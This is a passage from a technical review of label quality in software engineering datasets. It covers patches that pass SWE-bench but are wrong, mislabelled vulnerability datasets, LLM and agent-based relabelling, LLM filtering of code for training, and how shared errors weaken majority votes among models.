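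Patches for real projects can have problems that a benchmark's tests miss. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches that were written by three coding tools and had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue. When run against all of the project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

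They then had GPT-4o mini write tests that would pass with one patch and fail with the other. These tests exposed a difference from the reference in 260 patches, or 29.6%. One of these patches was meant to fix a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, which wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. The tool's patch skipped the check whenever that setting was off, so SymPy accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

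A patch can differ from the reference and still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches and found 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 impossible to classify with confidence, often because the issue didn't specify the relevant behaviour. If those 77 are typical, about 11% of all the passing patches are definitely wrong, or about 31% if every unclear patch is also wrong. An earlier manual check of 251 patches from another tool, cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), found that 12.75% were wrong but passed.

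Human review does not always settle whether a patch is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five opinions on each. All five developers agreed on only 118 of the patches.

Adding tests catches more wrong patches, but the new tests can also be wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the SWE-bench Verified tests by covering code that the old ones missed and by adding tests to catch deliberately faulty patches. Wu and colleagues report that the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. They had first revised or removed new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required details specific to the reference patch.

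Tests that a model writes from the issue alone are weaker evidence that a patch is correct. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues review, 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed such tests, but 50 of them failed the benchmark's hidden tests. The model's tests may be based on the same misreading of the issue as the bad patch.

*SWEPatchTest* (2026) measured this more strictly, by running model-written tests on many correct and incorrect patches for each issue. The best setup wrote tests that failed before the reference fix and passed after it on 59% of the tasks. The tests also accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one on only 9% of the tasks. Patches counted as correct if they passed the benchmark's official tests, so errors in those tests carry over into these results.

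Errors in the tests limit how accurate a judge can appear, as errors in people's labels do. If 11% of passing patches are wrong, a judge that always recognised correct code would score only about 94% on a balanced set like Ugare and Chandra's. Their judge's 93% therefore measures how well it predicts test results more than how well it recognises correct code.

Where tests exist, a judge is most useful on the patches that pass them. Asking the judge for an input that should make the patch fail is better than asking whether the patch is correct, because someone can run that input and see what happens. A person then only has to decide whether the software should behave that way.

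## Labelling vulnerable code

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to read private data or crash a server. Many tools for finding vulnerabilities are classifiers trained on functions labelled "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". Researchers have audited these labels unusually closely and found many errors.

### The usual recipe

Finding thousands of vulnerabilities by reading code would take experts far too long, so researchers usually start from commits that fixed a vulnerability. They find these commits by following links in public vulnerability databases or by searching commit messages for security terms. They then take the code from just before each fix and label every function that the commit changed as vulnerable. Big-Vul, a widely used dataset of C and C++ functions, was built this way, with all the other functions in the changed files labelled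 as not vulnerable.

This method produces errors because one commit often does several things. *CleanVul* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a ThingsBoard commit that fixed a flaw in input checking but also added a test, corrected a licence and removed unused imports. The team read 136 changes that came from supposed security fixes but did not fix a vulnerability. Of these, 41% concerned tests, 38% were ordinary bug fixes or new features, and most of the rest adapted other code to the fix. Some of the commits had nothing to do with security, including one from a computer game that a keyword search had selected because its message mentioned attacking peaceful towns.

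The "not vulnerable" labels rest on even less evidence, since they usually mean only that nobody has reported a flaw. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared three datasets and found that 10.5% of the distinct functions labelled "vulnerable" also appeared labelled "not vulnerable".

### What the audits found

*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) sampled 70 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets of real code. Two people with security experience read each function and its fix and decided whether the function was relevant to the reported flaw. Between 20% and 71% of the sampled labels were wrong, depending on the dataset.

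*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) uses a stricter standard, counting a function as vulnerable only if the patch fixed an actual security flaw and the function had caused that flaw. Risse and colleagues checked 100 functions from each of three datasets, and 39, 47 and 65 qualified, as Zhang and Chen report.

| Dataset | Source of the "vulnerable" labels | Correct, according to Croft and colleagues | Correct, according to Risse and colleagues |
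|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | Patches linked from a vulnerability database | 54% | 39% |
| Devign | Commits found by keyword, then checked by hand | 80% | 47% |
| D2A | Static-analyser warnings that disappeared after a bug fix | 29% | Not audited |
| DiverseVul | Commits that fixed vulnerabilities | Not audited | 65% |

D2A did worst because both its sources of evidence were poor. Over 97% of its warnings belonged to the analyser's least reliable class, and the search for security fixes wrongly treated words such as "memory" in commit messages as signs of a security fix. In Big-Vul, 47% of the errors came from linking a vulnerability to the wrong commit.

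The large gap on Devign probably comes partly from different standards. Croft and colleagues counted ambiguous cases as correct and did not check whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. But people also disagree about individual functions. When both teams labelled the same 70 functions from Big-Vul, they agreed on 77% of them, a kappa of 0.55.

Labelling is difficult partly because a function on its own rarely shows whether it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues found that in almost all cases nobody could tell without seeing the code that calls it. For example, a function that copies text into a fixed amount of memory is safe only if every caller checks the length first, so a person or model has to guess without seeing the callers.

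Datasets for training models to repair vulnerabilities have similar problems. Yadav and Wilson (*R+R*, 2025) examined one such dataset, which combines Big-Vul with another collection, focusing on the ten most dangerous types of weakness. They found that 56% of the samples had wrong labels and 44% lacked information needed to understand the flaw or its repair. Only 31% were both accurate and complete.

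Labelling by hand produces cleaner but smaller datasets. About 94% of the labels in the hand-checked dataset SVEN are correct, but it has only 803 vulnerable functions. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of the field, describes such datasets as small and unrepresentative.

### Scoring each change with a model

Li and colleagues used a language model to clean up data collected in the usual way, by searching commits for security terms. Their search of 5.4 million GitHub commits yielded 43,029 changed functions. They removed test code using simple rules based on file and function names. They then gave a model each remaining function before and after the change, along with the commit message and the other functions in the commit. The model returned a score from 0 (unrelated to fixing a vulnerability) to 4 (clearly focused on it).

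To measure the effect, the researchers labelled a random sample of 487 changes by hand. Only 28.7% of the original changes were genuine vulnerability fixes, compared with 90.6% of those that scored at least 3 (8,198 functions) and 97.3% of those that scored 4 (6,368 functions). Based on these figures, a cut-off of 3 keeps only about 60% of the genuine fixes, and a cut-off of 4 keeps about half. That loss is reasonable when the goal is clean training data, but it would be a serious problem for anyone trying to count vulnerabilities.

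The team also compared models on 775 changes that people had labelled with a kappa of 0.68. GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.82, while four other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored between 0.71 and 0.76. All five models are now old. GPT-4's F1 fell to 0.75 when the team asked for a yes-or-no answer instead of a score, and to 0.78 when they removed the other changed functions from the prompt. Removing the commit message made little difference.

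Cleaner labels made a small detector, GraphCodeBERT, more accurate, but still not good. It labelled 62% of the functions in SVEN correctly when trained on the cleaned data, compared with 52% when trained on the original data. On PrimeVul, another carefully labelled dataset, it scored 55% with the cleaned data and 52% with the original, while guessing would score 50% on either dataset.

### Finding the commit that introduced a flaw

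Some detectors assess each commit as a developer submits it, so their training data has to show which past commits introduced vulnerabilities. Labellers first identify the commit that fixed a flaw, then trace the repaired lines back through the project's history to the commit that introduced the flaw. The tracing is easy to get wrong, because an earlier commit may have edited a line that was already flawed.

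In *One Strategy Does Not Fit All*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared manual, rule-based and model-assisted labels for both steps, using commits from the Linux kernel and from OpenSSL, a library for encrypted communication. The methods often selected different commits. For OpenSSL, a strict rule-based method and a model-assisted one used the same vulnerability records but had only 16 fixes in common. A keyword search found 1,086 fixes, including 951 that neither of the other methods found.

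The researchers then trained 840 detectors on 28 datasets built from different combinations of labels. They measured what share of the vulnerable commits a developer would find by inspecting the 5% to 20% of commits that a detector ranked as most suspicious. The average was 36.4% when the commits that introduced vulnerabilities had model-assisted labels, and 36.9% when those labels came from rules designed to trace vulnerabilities. On Linux, where developers' notes supplied manual labels, the averages were 36.3% with model-assisted labels and 37.2% with manual ones.

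Model-assisted labels did slightly better than the vulnerability-specific rules, scoring 0.393 against 0.386, when detectors had to point to the vulnerable lines within a commit. A score of 1 means that a vulnerable line always ranks first. That test used only 40 commits, and both differences are too small to matter much in practice.

How the fixes were identified mattered more. Detectors found 38.2% of the vulnerable commits when the training data used manually identified fixes, 36.7% with model-assisted ones and 34.2% with those found by keyword search. Every dataset also included the available manual labels, which probably narrowed all these gaps. The OpenSSL results are also biased towards the vulnerability-specific rules, because that project's reference labels came from those rules.

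None of the labelling methods produced a good detector. The best average correlation between predictions and reference labels was about 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On this evidence, a project should make sure it has identified the right fixes before it considers paying for a model to trace them back.

### How models treat a static analyser's notes

The models in these studies based their opinions on text. Researchers often support such opinions with notes from a static analyser, although models in the ten-task study labelled analyser warnings poorly. The notes can also be wrong, so it matters whether a model checks them.

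Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this on 916 vulnerable functions, each paired with its patched version. They built their own analyser to control which notes were true. A false assurance was a note that a vulnerable function contained a safety check it lacked, and a false alarm was a note that a patched function lacked a check it contained. A model could refute either by reading the function. The study covered eleven model configurations and 16,572 verdicts.

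True notes raised accuracy by only about two points in the two configurations tested. The effect of false notes varied widely with their content. With true notes, deepseek-chat detected 75% of the vulnerable functions, but with false assurances about the same operations it detected 64%. False alarms instead increased the share of patched functions it correctly cleared, from 67% with true notes to 79%.

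This is probably because a false alarm leads the model to look for the supposedly missing check, which it then finds, while a false assurance leads it to stop looking. Deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%, although it could usually detect both kinds of error. When asked only to check the notes, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

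The researchers then committed to their prediction before testing seven new models. In six of them, false assurances swayed verdicts more than false alarms did. In four of the seven, false assurances lowered the share of vulnerable functions detected by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

In a first test, telling deepseek-chat to treat assurances as claims to verify raised its detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On new functions the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. A separate call that checked each note before the main verdict was more dependable, raising detection from 54% to 66% on 300 new pairs. A second model, qwen-plus, gained six points, which could also be chance.

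The notes were artificial and the functions were shown in isolation, so the effects may differ with a commercial analyser and a whole project. Still, a labelling project that uses analyser output should check statements that code is safe at least as carefully as warnings that it is vulnerable.

### Running the code to test a label

Zhang and Chen used an AI agent to test labels by running the code. The agent, based on Claude Opus 5.0, examined all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in Big-Vul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. It worked through six steps:

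1. **Rebuild the old version.** The agent restored the project as it was just before the fix, and checked that the function in the dataset matched the original.
2. **Plan a test.** It used the fix, the surrounding code and the vulnerability record to work out what might go wrong and which tool could detect it.
3. **Try to trigger the flaw.** It ran the old code and revised the test after each failed attempt.
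4. **Compare the two versions and locate the fault.** It ran the same test on the fixed version, and looked for evidence that the labelled function had caused the fault. A fault elsewhere in the program was not enough.
5. **Save the evidence.** It stored the code, test and logs so that other people could repeat the run.
6. **Decide.** It confirmed the label, corrected it or left it undecided. A fourth outcome covered functions for which it could not get a usable run.

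For example, one fix to the compression library zstd changed four functions. Big-Vul labels all four as vulnerable, although three of the changes only added debugging messages. The agent's first test did not count because the fault it produced was in the test program itself. A later test made the old library write one byte past the end of a block of memory, while the fixed version returned an error. A memory checker traced the write to one of the four functions. The agent confirmed that function's label and corrected the other three.

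| Outcome | Big-Vul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Corrected | 43.4% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 19.0% |
| Undecided | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| No usable run | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

PrimeVul did best, probably because it used a narrower rule. It labelled a function as vulnerable only if the vulnerability record named the function, or if the record named the file and the fix changed no other function in that file.

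Other people can check a saved test more easily than a score. Someone who doubts the test result for the zstd change can run both versions and see whether the faulty write occurs, whereas someone who doubts a model's score of 4 has to read the code and form another opinion. Testing costs more than scoring, at roughly $1.70 per function and $60,000 in total, and takes about 20 minutes of agent time per function. The agent can also still misinterpret what it observes when it runs the code.

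### Why a failed test does not prove safety

If the agent cannot trigger a flaw, the function may be safe, but the test may also have used the wrong input, missed the relevant lines or relied on a tool that cannot detect that kind of fault. One Big-Vul item contained only 23 lines of a 129-line function. The flaw was in the missing part, so the extract ran without a problem. In two other cases, the test reached the function but never ran the lines that the fix had changed.

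Zhang and Chen therefore required strong evidence for correcting a label. The agent had to save complete logs and show that both the function and the disputed lines had run. It needed the whole function, a test aimed at the suspected flaw, a tool that could detect that flaw, and a record of what it had tried. It also had to give a reason based on the code, such as an existing check that handles the dangerous case. If any of this was missing, the label stayed undecided.

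Even a corrected label means only that the suspected flaw was ruled out under the tested conditions. The function could still contain a different vulnerability, although the released dataset labels it "not vulnerable". The agent did not test the functions that already had that label, which make up the great majority of the dataset.

### How reliable the audit is

Two of the authors reviewed a random sample of 581 decisions without seeing what the agent had decided. They supported 90% to 92% of the confirmations, depending on the dataset, and 93% to 99% of the corrections. Of the 36 decisions they did not support, 12 conflicted with the evidence and 24 had too little evidence to support them. The reviewers had helped to write the criteria and worked from evidence that the agent had collected, so they could have missed the same things as the agent.

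Agreement with independent human labels was lower. The agent's kappa with the labels from Risse and colleagues was 0.55 on Big-Vul and 0.50 on DiverseVul. Its kappa with the labels from Croft and colleagues was 0.36. The agent agreed with Risse's team about as well as the two human teams agreed with each other, and less well with Croft's team. These figures exclude functions the agent could not decide on, which are probably harder than average.

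On Big-Vul, the stricter team had rejected 17 of the 48 labels that the agent confirmed, either because another function had caused the reported vulnerability or because the commit was not a security fix. The agent confirmed a label if it found any real defect caused by the function, even if it was not the reported one. The overall confirmation rate of 57.2% is therefore probably too high for someone who needs functions responsible for known vulnerabilities. The agent's corrections are more reliable, since the team disagreed with only 4 of 44.

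### What corrected labels did to detector scores

Zhang and Chen also scored five existing detectors, without retraining them, against the original and corrected labels. Every detector's F1 score was lower on the corrected labels, by 0.04 to 0.27 on Big-Vul and by 0.05 to 0.09 on DiverseVul. For LineVul on Big-Vul, F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.59 and precision from 91% to 47%. Many of the functions it had appeared to classify correctly had wrong labels. The researchers had also removed duplicates and undecided functions, so the label corrections may not account for the whole drop.

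Retraining on the corrected labels raised F1 for four of the five detectors on each dataset, and LineVul reached 0.66 on Big-Vul. But much of the gain on Big-Vul depended on the corrected functions in the test set. When the researchers removed those functions, the retrained LineVul scored 0.71 and the original scored 0.79. On DiverseVul, four detectors still did better after retraining. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

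The researchers then merged the three corrected datasets and trained the detectors again. The best one, CodeT5, found 40% of the vulnerable functions, and 45% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable. It labelled 96% of all functions correctly, slightly fewer than the 97% it would have got right by labelling every function safe.

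## Selecting code and coding tasks for training

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a code-writing model learns to predict the text of a vast number of source files, mostly from public projects. Later it trains on coding tasks like those in SWE-bench. There is too much material for people to read, so developers use language models to choose the files worth learning from and to drop tasks that are unclear or have unfair tests.

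### A large model scores a sample and a small one filters the rest

Scoring every file with a large model would be too expensive, so the usual solution is to have the model label a sample and train a simpler classifier on those labels. This approach goes back to *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes how Microsoft trained phi-1, a small code-writing model, on selected data. The researchers had GPT-4 label about 100,000 of 35 million Python files and snippets by how much a student could learn from them about basic coding. They then trained a random forest, a simple kind of classifier, to predict GPT-4's labels, so that they could filter the remaining files cheaply.

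To test the filter, the team trained models with 350 million parameters on filtered and unfiltered code, then tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The model trained on unfiltered code solved 20 problems (12.2%). The one trained on filtered code solved 29 (17.7%) after less than half as many training steps.

Two 2025 projects used the same method on more languages. *SmolLM2* (2025) built its Stack-Edu dataset by adapting a version of the method that *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) had developed for web pages. A large model scored code from 0 to 5 for educational quality, and a small classifier for each of 15 languages learned to predict the scores. In ByteDance's *Seed-Coder* (2025), a large model scored files from 0 to 10 on readability, modularity, clarity and reusability, and was supposed to give 0 to files that were mostly data, settings or automatically generated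 code.

| Project | Scored by the large model | Large model | Small model | Result of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | About 100,000 samples | GPT-4 | Random forest | Kept about 6 billion of 35 billion tokens |
| Stack-Edu | 500,000 samples per classifier | Llama 3 70B | 15 classifiers, one per language | Kept about 125 billion of 450 billion tokens |
| Seed-Coder | 222,066 files | DeepSeek-V2-Chat | Language model with 1.3 billion parameters | Dropped roughly the lowest-scoring 10% of files |

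(A token is one of the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.)

The filtering used to create Stack-Edu also raised scores on HumanEval from 20.7 to 25.6 for Python, and on versions of the test in other languages from 16.7 to 24.8 for C++, 18.2 to 22.4 for JavaScript and 17.6 to 22.7 for Java. The team chose the cut-offs using these same tests, which favours the filtered data. For Java they chose a lower cut-off that kept 92% of the code, yet the gain was about as large as for Python, where the filter removed more than half. Much of the benefit may therefore come from dropping the worst files.

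The method is still in use. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes sorting code into quality bands with a small scorer trained to imitate a large judge.

### What a quality score measures

The prompts behind these scores mainly cover teaching value, comments, naming and structure, so a file can do well on all of these and still be wrong. Gunasekar and colleagues print a file that their filter rated as having high educational value, but its function for the distance between two sets of points contains a bug. The function needs the squares of both sets, but it squares the first set twice.

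*Seed-Coder* gives another example, a neatly commented script that describes the weather. It prints "Freezing" only if the temperature is both below 0 and above 1, which is impossible. The prompt asked the large model to look for logical errors, but they were one of many criteria covered by a single overall score.

Scores can also reflect presentation more than content. When the Seed-Coder team scored web pages about code, shop pages and documentation scored high because they were tidy, while forums scored low even when they contained useful discussions, so the team had to set different cut-offs for different kinds of site. Keeping only the top-scoring source files can also be a mistake. *Olmo 3* (2025) reused Stack-Edu's classifiers and got better results from a weighted random sample of the top 20% of files than from only the highest-scoring ones, perhaps because those files are too much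 alike.

Few projects check the scores against human judgements. Stack-Edu's classifiers had an F1 above 0.7 for most languages, but this measures how well they reproduce Llama's labels. Seed-Coder's scorer differed from a model's scores by 0.91 points on average, and the team checked that model's scores only against two other models. According to the review *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), the DataMan project spent $13,858 to have a model label 35,700 documents but validated its prompt on only 20. A few hundred human labels would have added little to that cost.

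Developers could reply that human opinions matter less than whether the selected files improve the trained model. Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, measured this on a billion-parameter model. They trained the model on one sample for a single step and checked whether its predictions on programming tasks improved. Selecting samples this way produced better models, but the selected samples differed considerably from those a language model scored highly. Different programming tasks also benefited from different samples, so no single quality score could be right for all of them. This method is too slow for a full dataset, and small models were poor at predicting its results.

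Scoring code with a model can also add little to a filter that takes less computation. Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, continued training an 8-billion-parameter model on Python files filtered in several ways. Filtering with a linter, a program that checks code against fixed style rules, raised the HumanEval score by more than a point. Adding scores from Llama 3.3 70B raised it by less than another point, or fewer than two problems. The team dropped the scores and had Llama rewrite the files instead. This took 22% more computation than scoring them and raised results by at least 12 points over two rounds of rewriting.

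Most of these comparisons use HumanEval, whose short, self-contained functions resemble textbook exercises. A filter for educational code is likely to look effective on such a test, but the result provides little evidence about whether the filter helps with work on large projects.

### The human standard for coding tasks

For a coding task, the labeller decides whether the issue is clear enough to solve and whether the tests would accept every valid solution. Tests can also be too weak and let wrong patches pass. Labelling mistakes directly affect reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when the tests pass. If the labeller misses a test that is too narrow, training penalises the model for a correct patch.

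Most projects use the SWE-bench Verified labels as their standard. These labels come from 93 developers, with three people rating each task. For issues, a rating of 0 or 1 means the issue is clear enough to attempt, while 2 or 3 means important information is missing. The next table, calculated from counts in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, shows how often the three raters agreed.

| | Issue is clear | Tests are fair |
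|---|---|---|
| All three said yes | 1,049 (62%) | 660 (39%) |
| The three disagreed | 589 (35%) | 718 (42%) |
| All three said no | 61 (4%) | 321 (19%) |

OpenAI's rule, which takes the most severe rating, classes 650 issues as unclear, but only 61 of them were rated unclear by all three developers. This strict rule makes sense for a benchmark, where losing some good tasks does little harm. It also makes the labels hard to predict, because a model would have to anticipate an objection that only one developer in three might raise.

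### SWE-rebench, a model trained on the human labels

In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) automatically collected 21,336 Python tasks, too many to label by hand. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 72B on the human labels and had it predict whether each issue was clear, whether its tests were correct and whether the task would take more than an hour. Its input was the issue, the reference patch and the tests. The table shows how well the model did on 413 tasks held back from training.

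| What the model had to find | Number in the 413 tasks | Found before fine-tuning | Found after fine-tuning | Precision after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear issues | 84 | 26% | 20% | 47% |
| Faulty tests | 180 | 12% | 42% | 69% |
| Tasks of more than an hour | 100 | 78% | 71% | 60% |

The model's overall accuracy on clarity was 79%, slightly below the 80% it would have scored by labelling every issue "clear". It found only about 17 of the 84 unclear issues, slightly fewer than before fine-tuning. Training helped much more with faulty tests, although the model still missed more than half of them. Badertdinov and colleagues published the labels with the tasks and let users decide which tasks to drop, but a user who keeps every task labelled "clear" will also keep most of the unclear ones.

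### Repeated labels and several judges

*SPICE*, the language-model labeller by Oliva and colleagues, needs no fine-tuning. It gives the model written guidance on what makes an issue unclear, and uses a coding agent to find the parts of the project relevant to judging the tests. It labels each task several times and combines the answers, which reduces only random errors.

*SWE-rebench V2* compared SPICE's clarity prompt with four others, using the human labels as the reference. SPICE's prompt found 34% of the unclear issues, and 59% of the issues it flagged were unclear. The prompt with the highest recall found 40%. Changing the model didn't fix the low recall. With one standard prompt, seven models found between 5% and 24% of the unclear issues, and Claude Opus 4.5 found 16%. For six of the seven, at least 75% of the issues they flagged were unclear.

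The team wanted to avoid discarding good tasks, so it chose the prompt with the highest precision, 83%, even though that prompt found only 10% of the unclear issues. Three models then labelled each issue, and the team kept a task only if all three labelled its issue clear. This removed 8,300 of 41,349 tasks, or 20%. The combined filter probably finds more unclear issues than a single model does, since one "unclear" label is enough to remove a task. The paper reports a recall of 6% for "consensus" between the three models, but that figure appears to describe a rule that removes a task only if all three label its issue unclear.

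One of the three models, gpt-oss-120b, also labelled specific problems in the remaining tasks, such as tests that require a function name missing from the issue. In a small sample matched for language and patch size, five models given three attempts solved 26% to 34% of the tasks without such problems and 4% to 8% of those with them. The labels seem to identify real problems, although the flagged tasks may also be harder in other ways. The team did not test whether either kind of filtering improves a trained model.

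### ExLabel, which learns rules from past labels

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, from October 2026, introduces a labeller called ExLabel that builds up a collection of written lessons from tasks people have already labelled. It starts with an empty collection and processes each labelled task as follows:

1. The model summarises the kind of task, what the issue asks for and what the tests check.
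2. A search finds the ten most similar lessons in the collection, and the model picks the three most useful.
3. The model labels the task and gives its reasons.
4. It compares its answer with the human label and notes, then writes a lesson about the principle involved, what worked and, if it was wrong, what went wrong.
5. It adds the lesson to the collection, and may revise or delete older lessons that conflict with it.

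For a new task, ExLabel runs only the first three steps. It doesn't change the underlying model, so people can read the lessons and the method works with different models.

To test ExLabel, the researchers built a benchmark called SWE-TQ from the SWE-bench labels and similar labels for seven other programming languages. They kept only tasks on which all the annotators agreed. They then removed "clear" labels from issues whose key information was available only through an external link, and "adequate" labels from tests that required an exact error message the issue did not state, because they considered these labels mistaken. Two researchers made these decisions with a kappa of 0.93. For the Python tasks, they removed 34 of 1,110 clarity labels and 148 of 981 test labels, even though three developers had agreed on every one.

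Some of the removed labels may have been right. In one example, the issue was that Django's command-line tools showed a long error trace instead of a short usage message. The test expects an exact message about an invalid number, which the issue doesn't quote. But Python's standard argument parser produces that message automatically, so a correct fix would probably pass. The three developers who accepted the test may have known this.

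The researchers compared ExLabel with SPICE and four other methods, running each method with three models. ExLabel had the highest F1 in all 12 comparisons. On clarity, its average F1 was 44% higher than the next-best method's for Python (0.59 versus 0.41) and 50% higher for the other languages. On tests, it was 24% higher for Python and 18% higher for the other languages. Averaged over models and languages, ExLabel wrongly flagged 3.3% of the good tasks on clarity and 15.1% on tests.

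The next table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Luna. The counts follow from the reported F1 scores and false-positive rates.

| Test set | Flawed tasks | ExLabel: found / false alarms | SPICE: found / false alarms | F1, ExLabel and SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, Python | 18 of 300 | 11 / 7 | 18 / 81 | 0.61 and 0.31 |
| Clarity, other languages | 26 of 573 | 9 / 32 | 19 / 243 | 0.27 and 0.13 |
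| Tests, Python | 56 of 165 | 52 / 23 | 50 / 26 | 0.79 and 0.76 |
| Tests, other languages | 62 of 348 | 37 / 86 | 43 / 136 | 0.40 and 0.36 |

With this model, ExLabel's advantage comes mostly from fewer false alarms. SPICE found more of the flawed tasks in three of the four sets, so it may be the better choice for someone who has plenty of tasks and wants to keep as few flawed ones as possible. ExLabel was still unreliable outside Python, where only 9 of the 41 issues it flagged as unclear really were. The clarity results also rest on few flawed tasks, with only 18 in Python.

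ExLabel had an advantage over SPICE in this comparison because it learned from labels that came from the same groups of annotators as the test labels and had been cleaned by the same rules. SPICE had not seen those labels. However, ExLabel is designed to learn from past labels, and access to them was not enough by itself. A simpler method that showed the model the three most similar labelled tasks did much worse on Python tests, with an F1 of 0.21.

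### A test that demands an exact message

The Django task about the `length_is` template filter shows what the lessons add. Its test requires the warning to be worded as in the reference patch, but the issue never gives that wording. A patch that displays "length_is is deprecated, use length instead" therefore fails, even though it does what the issue asks.

The model without lessons counted the test's match with the reference patch as a sign of a good test. SPICE found the right files but reached the same conclusion. The match was the problem, since someone working from the issue cannot know the wording. Two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, searched the project, found other tests that check exact warnings, and so classified the check as normal practice. That may well be true in Django, where the same developers write the code and the tests, but the check is still unfair to someone who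 sees only the issue.

ExLabel retrieved a lesson warning against tests that could reject reasonable alternatives, and correctly labelled the test inadequate. GPT-5.6 Luna found 4 of the 56 inadequate test suites in the Python test set without lessons and 52 with them. Codex, using the same model, found 17. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from lacking the annotators' standard rather than from missing code. A project could put a rule like the one in this lesson directly into its labelling instructions.

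### Whether filtering tasks improves the trained model

The researchers then used each method to filter 5,000 random tasks from SWE-rebench. DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempted the tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the successful attempts that remained after filtering. They tested the resulting models on SWE-bench Verified.

| Filter | Tasks removed | Successful attempts left | Solved on SWE-bench Verified |
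|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,309 | 54.4% |
| Model without lessons | 2,140 | 1,424 | 51.0% |
| Similar labelled tasks as examples | 2,248 | 1,390 | 57.8% |
| Codex | 2,471 | 1,361 | 57.4% |
| Claude Code | 2,465 | 1,330 | 55.6% |
| SPICE | 4,124 | 582 | 57.6% |
| ExLabel | 3,276 | 1,087 | 66.2% |

The paper reports that ExLabel's result was 14.5% better than the best alternative and 21.7% better than no filtering. These are also relative gains, equal to 8.4 and 11.8 percentage points, or 42 and 59 more of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Labelling all 5,000 tasks with ExLabel cost about $35. Filtering the tasks before generating attempts would also cut the cost of generation from $1,681 to $461.

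This is the most direct evidence so far that labels for task quality can improve a coding model, though filtering with a poor labeller did worse than not filtering. It is less clear why ExLabel helped so much. The training data contained only attempts that had passed the tests, so tests that reject correct patches could not have added bad examples. Such tests may still have selected for attempts that guessed a hidden detail, and weak tests may have let wrong patches through. ExLabel also learned partly from the labels that OpenAI used to select SWE-bench Verified, so it may tend to select training tasks that resemble the benchmark. Testing the model on tasks selected in another way would help to show whether this contributed to the gain.

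OpenAI's 2026 re-examination of SWE-bench Verified found at least 82 flawed tasks among the 500, more than the labels had suggested. Badertdinov and colleagues also warn that models may have seen the benchmark's tasks during training, which would inflate their scores. Both problems affect all the models in the table, so they cast more doubt on the 66.2% figure than on ExLabel's lead. They matter more for anyone who uses the human labels to train or test a labeller. For example, all three developers accepted the test that required the unmentioned name `get_annotation`, although it has the same flaw as the Django test.

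## Combining several models and sending doubtful items to people

Labelling projects commonly use four methods to combine labels or choose which items to send to people. In a majority vote, several models label each item and the most common label wins. Unanimity with escalation accepts a label only if every model gives it, and people decide the rest. Repeated sampling gives one model the same item several times and takes its most common answer. Routing by confidence keeps a model's high-confidence labels and sends the other items to people. Several models can still agree on a wrong label, like the developers who checked SWE-bench Verified.

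### How shared errors weaken a vote

Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, each is right on 85% of items, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.85³ = 61.4% of items, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 32.5%. The majority is therefore right on 93.9%.

Now suppose all three models mislabel the same 10% of items, perhaps because the instructions leave out a rule. To be right on 85% overall, each must be right on 0.85 / 0.90 = 94.4% of the remaining items. If their errors on those items are independent, the majority is right on 99.1% of them, but only 89.2% of all items.

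| | Independent errors | All three fail together on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 93.9% | 89.2% |
| All three agree | 61.8% | 85.8% |
| Unanimous labels that are wrong | 0.5% | 11.7% |
| Right after people settle every disagreement correctly | 99.7% | 90.0% |

When models make the same errors, they agree more often and so look more reliable. But almost 12% of the unanimous labels are wrong, and nobody reviews them. Paying people to settle the disagreements gains less than one percentage point.

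Repeated sampling is especially prone to this problem because every answer comes from the same model. If a model labels an item correctly 70% of the time, the majority of five answers is right 84% of the time, but if it is correct only 30% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time. Repetition reduces random variation, which is why SPICE uses it, but it also reinforces mistakes the model usually makes. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which introduces a code-review benchmark, runs its labelling pipeline three times as a consistency filter and then has developers re-examine every remaining task.

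### What votes have achieved on software data

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) used three models from different companies to label the main purpose of 5,303 commits, such as fixing a defect or adding a feature. This cost about $47. One of the researchers labelled 618 of the commits without seeing the models' answers.

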